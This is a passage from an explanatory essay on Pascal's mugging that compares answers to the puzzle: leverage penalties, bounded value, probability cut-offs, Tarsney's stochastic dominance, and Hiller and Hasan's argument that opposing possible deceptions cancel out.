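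The economist Robin Hanson proposed a better reason for such a penalty, which is that very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of very many. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* records Yudkowsky's objection that the penalty could apply even to a claim probable enough to matter. A penalty that grows with the promise can also become so large that no evidence a person could gather in a lifetime would overcome it, which makes the credence nearly as hard to raise as a credence of 0.

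A second answer is that value has a ceiling. If nothing can be worth more than 10¹⁵ happy days, the mugger's best offer has an expected value of a tenth of a day, and Pascal keeps his wallet. The ceiling is high enough to count everyone alive, since 8 billion people with forty years left have about 10¹⁴ days between them. But about 70 billion such people would reach it, and any more people would add no value. The ceiling also has to be low relative to Pascal's credence. If he had given the mugger one chance in 10¹⁴, he would still have paid.

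Pascal could instead ignore every probability below some cut-off, such as Borel's one in 10¹⁵. Hiller and Hasan object that any probability can be divided into tiny ones. There is a non-negligible chance that the mugger knocks Pascal out in the next minute, but the chance that he does it in any particular quadrillionth of a second is negligible. Pascal must therefore group the moments together before he applies the cut-off, and the cut-off doesn't specify which possibilities to group. Cut-offs also do badly when many people use them. As Kolmogorov warned, ignored risks add up: if 8 billion people each ignore a one in a million risk of death, about 8,000 of them will die.

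In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) looks for a rule that needs neither a ceiling nor a cut-off. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. Tarsney requires people to choose a dominant option when there is one. He shows that if a person is uncertain enough about how much value the world contains whatever they choose, many ordinary good gambles become dominant, but those that depend on sufficiently tiny chances of extreme payoffs don't. Pascal may therefore refuse to pay. Refusing isn't dominant either, because paying gives him a better chance of 10¹⁸ happy days, so he may also pay.

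Any answer strong enough to justify refusing the mugger may also justify refusing people with better arguments. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour) describes a mugger who cites research on threats to humanity's survival and points to the vast number of people who might live if it survives. He claims no magical powers, and it is much less obvious that one should refuse him.

### Deceivers that cancel out

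Hiller and Hasan's own answer is that Pascal has considered only what he might gain by handing over his wallet. A stranger from the mugger's dimension might also give him 10¹⁸ happy days for refusing. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger keeping his promise, so the two possibilities cancel and he only has to compare keeping his wallet with losing it.

The evil demon matters little in practice for the same reason. A demon might punish everyone who trusts her senses or everyone who doubts them. It might be hiding the fact that the additive is deadly or that ordinary salt is. Unless a person has some reason to think one possibility more likely than the other, the demon gives her no reason to act differently.

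The symmetry fails when there is such a reason. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal takes several steps back from the mugger because distance makes a blow less likely at every moment and nothing makes it more likely. The official with the salt should worry if the additive's maker ran the experiments, since the maker has a motive to hide a danger and none to invent one. If that raises her credence that the additive is deadly to three in a billion, while her credence for the untreated salt stays at one in a billion, using the additive adds 16 expected deaths.

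Yudkowsky doubted that cancelling could defeat the mugger, because the chances of a reward for paying and for refusing would have to balance exactly. Suppose Pascal thinks a reward for paying is one part in a billion more likely than a reward for refusing, so that the two credences differ by one in 10²⁵. That difference hardly matters if the mugger promises 10¹⁸ days, but it is worth 100,000 days if he promises 10³⁰. The mugger has also said he will reward paying, which is some reason to think that reward more likely. Hiller and Hasan answer that someone with such powers would hardly need a wallet, so the request is evidence that he is lying. That is plausible, but it makes the mugger less credible without guaranteeing that the remaining chances balance. Pascal is safer if he also thinks value has an upper limit.

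The demon has made no promises, so there is much less to upset the balance. Where a possible deception does favour one side, that side is often the ordinary view. Suppose someone at the edge of a cliff gives a 1% probability to dreaming. If she jumps and is awake, she will die, whereas if she stays and is dreaming, she will lose almost nothing.
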